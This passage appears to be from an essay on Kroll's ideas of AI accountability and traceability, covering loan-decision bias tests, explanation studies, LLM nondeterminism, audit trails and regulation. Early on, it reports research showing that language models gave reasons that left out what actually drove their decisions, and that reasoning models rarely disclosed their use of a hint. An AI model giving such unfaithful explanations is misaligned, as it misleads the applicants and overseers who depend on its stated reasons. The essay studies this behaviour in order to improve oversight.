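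They found such attributes in all seven models. Five models approved women slightly more often than men, by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.4 points more often if they wrote formally. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but only 12.4% of its responses mentioned religion in cases where the decision changed. In one case, it received two versions of an application that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was that his debts were too high for his income, and the stated reason for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed those same debts.

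This looks very much like Kroll's just-so story, but a single pair is weak evidence, because a language model's answer may change on a second run anyway. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. The effects are small, the applications were artificial, and the rewritten versions may sometimes have changed more than the researchers intended, though they discarded 42% of the candidate attributes for this kind of reason. On the other hand, they may have missed some hidden influences, because they counted a model as having cited an attribute even if its output mentioned the attribute only to call it irrelevant.

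Earlier work reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly found that models trained to reason at length disclosed their reliance on a hint in their instructions less than 20% of the time. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. A loan decision based on a short file probably doesn't require much written reasoning, so this evidence offers lenders little reassurance.

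Human loan officers also give reasons that had little to do with how they decided, and Kroll accepts that an unrelated justification is sometimes enough. But a bank can show its model the same file thousands of times with one sentence changed, which it can't do with an employee. Arcuschin and colleagues found the influence of religion by comparing a model's outputs in this way, after it was missing from the model's own explanations.

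### Do explanations help people decide?

Explanations might still help a doctor or loan officer decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. Kroll sensibly proposes testing whether people and the system together perform a particular task better with explanations than without them.

Studies of whether explanations help people perform better with AI have had mixed results. In Haag's (2025) meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. In medicine, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

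More persuasive explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw only an AI system's prediction, while others also saw a neutral explanation or one designed to persuade. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones, though the comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

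Explanations seem to help more when they tell people something they couldn't already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive writing. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because readers could already see most of what the explanations told them. The medical review also mentions two studies in which explaining wrong advice made clinicians trust the system less, the opposite of what Kroll feared. So explanations can mislead people, as Kroll warns, but they don't always. These experiments tested people who use AI advice, and provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps a refused applicant to appeal.

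### When the makers can't explain the model either

The strongest objection to Kroll is that large learned models are opaque even to the companies that make them. The 2017 article allowed for decision rules that no human can explain, but a year later Kroll called inscrutability a fallacy. The two positions are compatible only if "inscrutable" means that nobody can learn anything useful about a system by any method, and few people who worry about opaque models mean that.

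Kroll's claim that inscrutability is a choice can mean that the model is not really opaque, or that nobody had to use an opaque model. He needs only the second claim to hold a bank responsible. If a bank could have used a short formula but chose a neural network it couldn't explain, it can't use the network's complexity as an excuse, even if Selbst and Barocas are right that the complexity is real.

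The argument is harder to sustain for general-purpose models. Google did not build Gemma to approve loans, so a lender that uses it for this must judge for itself whether the model is fit for the job. Presumably nobody asked for formal writing to raise an applicant's chances, so no design document will explain why it did. The intensional route can show whether the lender looked for such effects before using the model, but not where they came from. That leaves mainly extensional testing, which can miss rare cases and any influence that nobody thought to look for.

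Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys compared neural networks with physicists' Monte Carlo simulations, which use large numbers of random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. This supports Kroll's preference for validation over explanation, but it also counts against his title, since the simulations were both useful and inscrutable. The comparison is also limited, because a bank may owe a reason to a person it turns down, while a physics simulation doesn't make decisions about people.

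Kroll argues that in hard cases, a company shouldn't use a system it can't show is adequate. If it does, and causes harm that more responsible behaviour would have avoided, he considers that malpractice. A regulator could easily apply this standard to a lender that had done no testing. It would be much harder to apply to one that had tested for sex and race but not for formal writing, and Kroll admitted in 2018 that what counts as responsible enough was "almost entirely unexplored".

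## Traceability and outside review in AI governance

A regulator who wants to know whether a lender tested its model responsibly has to find out what the lender did and who made the decisions. Kroll calls the property that makes this possible traceability, the ability to link what a system did to how, why and by whom it was built and run. An ordinary log covers only what the system did. It might show that the lender's software gave an applicant a score of 540 and turned her down. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll joins that log to records of how people built the system, for what purpose, and how they thought it worked when they made their decisions. A reviewer could then also learn why the lender wanted a score at all, who chose the training data, and who decided that 540 was too low.

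Kroll examined how AI principles and other policy documents from around the world had already expressed the principle of traceability, and derived from them a set of requirements for software. He then matched these requirements to existing tools, techniques and procedures, and identified where practitioners lack what traceability requires. The result is meant to show how, when and why transparency can serve accountability, so it gives a more specific purpose to the disclosure that Kroll and colleagues had criticised in 2017.

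### Tracing one bad mortgage recommendation

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe what such records might look like for a language model. One of their invented cases is BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions while human loan officers make the final lending decisions. A customer follows its advice, but the bank's underwriters tell her that the mortgage it recommended is unsuitable for her income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on her complaint, and the bank opens a review.

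The reviewers would probably start with the conversation log, which can show what she asked, what the assistant answered, and which interest rates it looked up. This might settle the matter at once, for example if she had typed in the wrong income. But the log can't show why the assistant answered as it did.

The reviewers would then need to know exactly which system was running. The bank had fine-tuned another company's model, written standard instructions for it, chosen settings that control its answers, and connected it to a catalogue of mortgage products. A change to any of these could have produced the bad advice. If the bank kept every version, they could put the same question to the old and new versions and see which change altered the answer.

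The training records show which data the bank used, where they came from, and who allowed their use. Suppose the bank had trained BankGPT on old customer service transcripts in which staff recommended a product that the bank has since restricted. The transcripts would be a plausible cause, but the records would prove only that the model was trained on them. To find out whether they mattered, somebody would have to retrain the model without them or run another experiment.

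Test results show what the bank knew before launch. If it had tested the assistant only on customers with steady salaries, bad advice to a self-employed customer came from a gap in testing that somebody could have noticed. The approvals show who accepted that gap, which customers and uses they approved the assistant for, and whether anyone waived a requirement or rushed out a fix. They connect the bad advice to human decisions, which a log alone can't do, although a signature doesn't prove that the person who signed had read the test results.

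Ojewale and colleagues say that companies often scatter this information across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single chronological ledger that would reveal any later alteration, and they provide a Python library to show that companies can build one. But such a ledger protects an entry only after somebody has made it. A manager could still record an approval that never took place, just as the official could slip fake applications into the visa lottery before the draw. The bank's ledger also can't contain much of the base model's history unless the company that made the model shares it.

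### Getting the same answer twice

Reviewers who put the customer's question to BankGPT again may get a different answer, even from the same version. Kroll argued in 2018 that when a system isn't reproducible, poor engineering is to blame, because computers are deterministic and engineers can make even systems that need randomness fully reproducible. He calls it malpractice when a system should be reproducible and isn't. He thinks reproducibility is especially important in scientific research and in decisions by public bodies.

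Language models seem to be a counterexample, because they can answer the same question differently even when set to avoid chance. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into each choice. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likeliest token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test at this setting in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

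The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and to save time it splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the numbers used to compute an answer. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

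Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, soon adopted the same approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.

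Kroll was right that reproducibility is a design choice, though his remark about deterministic machines makes it sound easier than it was. The server was already deterministic, in that the same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but no customer controls who else is using it. To repeat her answer on an ordinary server, the bank would have to recreate how the server had grouped her request with other customers' requests.

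The fix also has limits. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) found that answers can also vary with the hardware, software and numerical precision, so the bank would need to record those too. If the bank rents the model over the internet, only the provider can change how the server performs the calculations.

Whether a lack of reproducibility amounts to malpractice depends on what the system is for. A 60% slowdown would be hard to justify for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it seems reasonable for a lender whose customers may contest its decisions. Storing each answer takes fewer resources and is enough to prove what the assistant told a customer. Exact reruns let an investigator change one detail and know that any difference in the answer comes from that change. This would have helped with the two loan applications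 that differed only in a sentence about religion, by ruling out random variation as an explanation for the different decisions. Even then, the model might have reacted to the extra words rather than to the religion.

### When the records match but the decision is still wrong

A rerun is only possible if the bank knows exactly what it was running, and the platforms that companies use to release AI systems often don't record this well. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 such platforms, looking for a digest of the system's full configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings. A digest is a short string calculated from the content, much like the commitments in Kroll's lottery, so a changed configuration gives a different digest. None of the platforms recorded one by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for running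 models and agents recorded a version number, but that is only a label and can end up attached to the wrong thing.

Azarang describes a real case in which a company's software required an AI system to pass an evaluation before release. The software approved the new version, but the field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all 14 evidence records, and none of the company's own checks detected this.

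Azarang's main argument is that even good traceability does not justify a decision. Traceable records show how things are related, but a release is justified only if evidence supported it at the time. Suppose the bank tests BankGPT in March, rewrites its instructions in April, and approves it in May based on the March results. Every record is accurate and a reviewer can trace the release back to the tests, but nobody tested the system the bank approved. Azarang wants an automatic check to block such a release. The check would require that the tested and released systems match, that the evidence comes from the released version rather than an earlier one, and that someone with the right authority approved that version at the right point in the process.

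This objection to Kroll is weaker than it sounds, because Kroll's version of traceability includes the reasons for decisions, and Kroll had already warned in 2020 that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. Azarang's check would come before the release, when refusing it could still protect the customer, whereas Kroll relies mostly on an overseer who reviews cases afterwards. But the check is formal, so a bank could pass it with tests that didn't check whether customers could afford their mortgages. Azarang also accepts that the check can't distinguish a careful approval from one given as a formality.

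Record-keeping also changes how people work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, but that some employees resisted the practices it imposed. People who know that a regulator may read their records have a reason to settle awkward questions in conversation instead. The records may also contain a lot of information about staff and customers. These are not reasons to stop keeping records, but a regulator shouldn't assume that people were candid in them, even when the records are complete.

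### What specialists left open in 2023

In October 2023, Kroll and three colleagues organised a week-long seminar on these problems at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar's report, *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), ends with questions participants wrote on cards. They asked how to make traceability standards enforceable, whether companies can keep records without enabling surveillance, and what role auditors should play. One participant also asked what might be lost by focusing on accountability.

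One discussion group pointed out that an authorised body investigates every aircraft crash, but no such body exists for software unless it causes physical harm. Another concluded that today's software is essentially unaccountable. It also thought that software is now too fast and too widespread for human bureaucracies to check, so much of the checking has to be automatic. These views came from a varied group and are not necessarily Kroll's, but they are considerably less optimistic than much of his 2020 chapter.

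### What governments require

Governments were asking for traceability before Kroll wrote his paper on it. An expert group advising the European Commission had named it as one of three parts of transparency, according to *FUTURE-AI* (2021). In February 2020, the US Defense Department made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI. Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology and how it was developed, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable.

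These personnel work for or with the department, while Kroll also wants outsiders to be able to check. There is a security reason for the difference. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends logs, audits and support for criminal investigations, but warns that an adversary could use a poorly protected audit trail to learn how a system works and attack it. That risk is a good reason to withhold the records from the public, but not from an independent inspector with a security clearance.

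Kroll's influence on these rules is easy to overstate. He drew his requirements from existing policy documents, so the influence ran at least partly from governments to him. Where later laws resemble his proposals, the resemblance shows agreement, but not that their drafters took the idea from him. There is better evidence that he has influenced other researchers. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) cites his paper on the role of traceability in AI regulation, and Chappidi and colleagues list it among the broader approaches to record-keeping.

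The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary. It encourages companies to document their systems but does not itself penalise those that don't. Ojewale and colleagues describe traceability as one of the framework's core characteristics of trustworthy AI. This slightly overstates its place, since the framework lists "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic and does not list traceability separately.

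The EU AI Act is much closer to what Kroll wants. Companies that make high-risk systems must document how they developed them and build in automatic logging, and authorities can demand the records and impose fines. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and they too have been postponed to December 2027. For now, the Act doesn't require a European bank to have such logs for its scoring model, although the GDPR already requires it to keep some records of how it processes personal data.

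California relies more on disclosure. Under SB 53, signed in September 2025, the largest developers of advanced AI models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Kroll's criticism of disclosure applies here, since the public can read a company's account of its precautions but has little means of checking it. However, SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties for false statements, which provides some of the enforcement that Kroll thinks disclosure usually lacks.

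### What an outside reviewer can see

Even when a company keeps good records, it matters who can see them. Suppose the bank publishes a report concluding that BankGPT rarely gives harmful advice and that the bank's monitoring catches most of it. The report leaves out customers' conversations because they contain financial details, but the bank shows them to an outside auditor.

The auditor finds several conversations in which the monitoring missed obviously bad advice, and concludes that the monitoring is weaker than the report suggests. A careful reader of the public report could not have discovered this.

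In a case like this, showing sensitive material to a chosen reviewer achieves more than publishing a version the company has redacted, as Kroll would expect. But Kaminski's complaint about secrecy exceptions also applies, since the public version lacks the most useful information. The public also has to take the auditor's word for what the conversations show, which falls short of the verifiability Kroll asks for.

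An auditor like this can criticise the bank but can't penalise it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that the obligation to explain oneself must be enforceable. By that standard, the audit is valuable as evidence that a regulator or court can act on. Cooper and colleagues also argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action should almost always be able to demand an explanation, so the customer who received the bad advice would also have a claim to one.

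The auditors' independence is also a problem if the bank chooses and pays them. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law often requires those audits, and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly. Without similar rules, the bank could simply replace an auditor who criticized it.

### Models without a single purpose

The first step in Kroll's method is to establish what a system is for. This works well for a credit score, but a general-purpose language model may write poems, fix software and answer medical questions. Its maker can't list everything it is supposed to do, so a reviewer may have excellent records but no specification to compare them with. The Dagstuhl participants also left this question open.

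Part of the answer is that a model acquires a purpose when somebody puts it to use. The maker of a base model may never have thought about mortgages, but the bank that turned it into BankGPT did, and can say what good mortgage advice would be. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of a provider. This is reasonable, but it can make the bank responsible for behaviour that comes from training it knows little about. The Act therefore also requires the makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to the companies that build on their models.

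Kroll suggested in his 2020 slides that people can act freely while guessing how an overseer will judge them, and that the overseer can judge each case on its facts, without a general rule. Regulators could therefore build policy case by case. After the BankGPT complaint, they might decide that an assistant must check a customer's income before it recommends a mortgage, and other banks would then know what to expect.

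But the regulator can learn from bad advice only after somebody has received it. This may be tolerable for mortgages, where the bank can often compensate the customer, but it is a poor way to deal with catastrophic risks. For those, developers could follow the aircraft engineers Kroll admires and start with properties that must always hold. Even if a developer can't list everything its model is for, it can state what the model must never do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and keep evidence that it doesn't. Aircraft engineers can often give strong evidence for such guarantees because they understand the parts they use. Developers of large models don't yet understand their models that well, so their evidence would have to come mainly from tests, and no set of tests can cover everything a user might ask.
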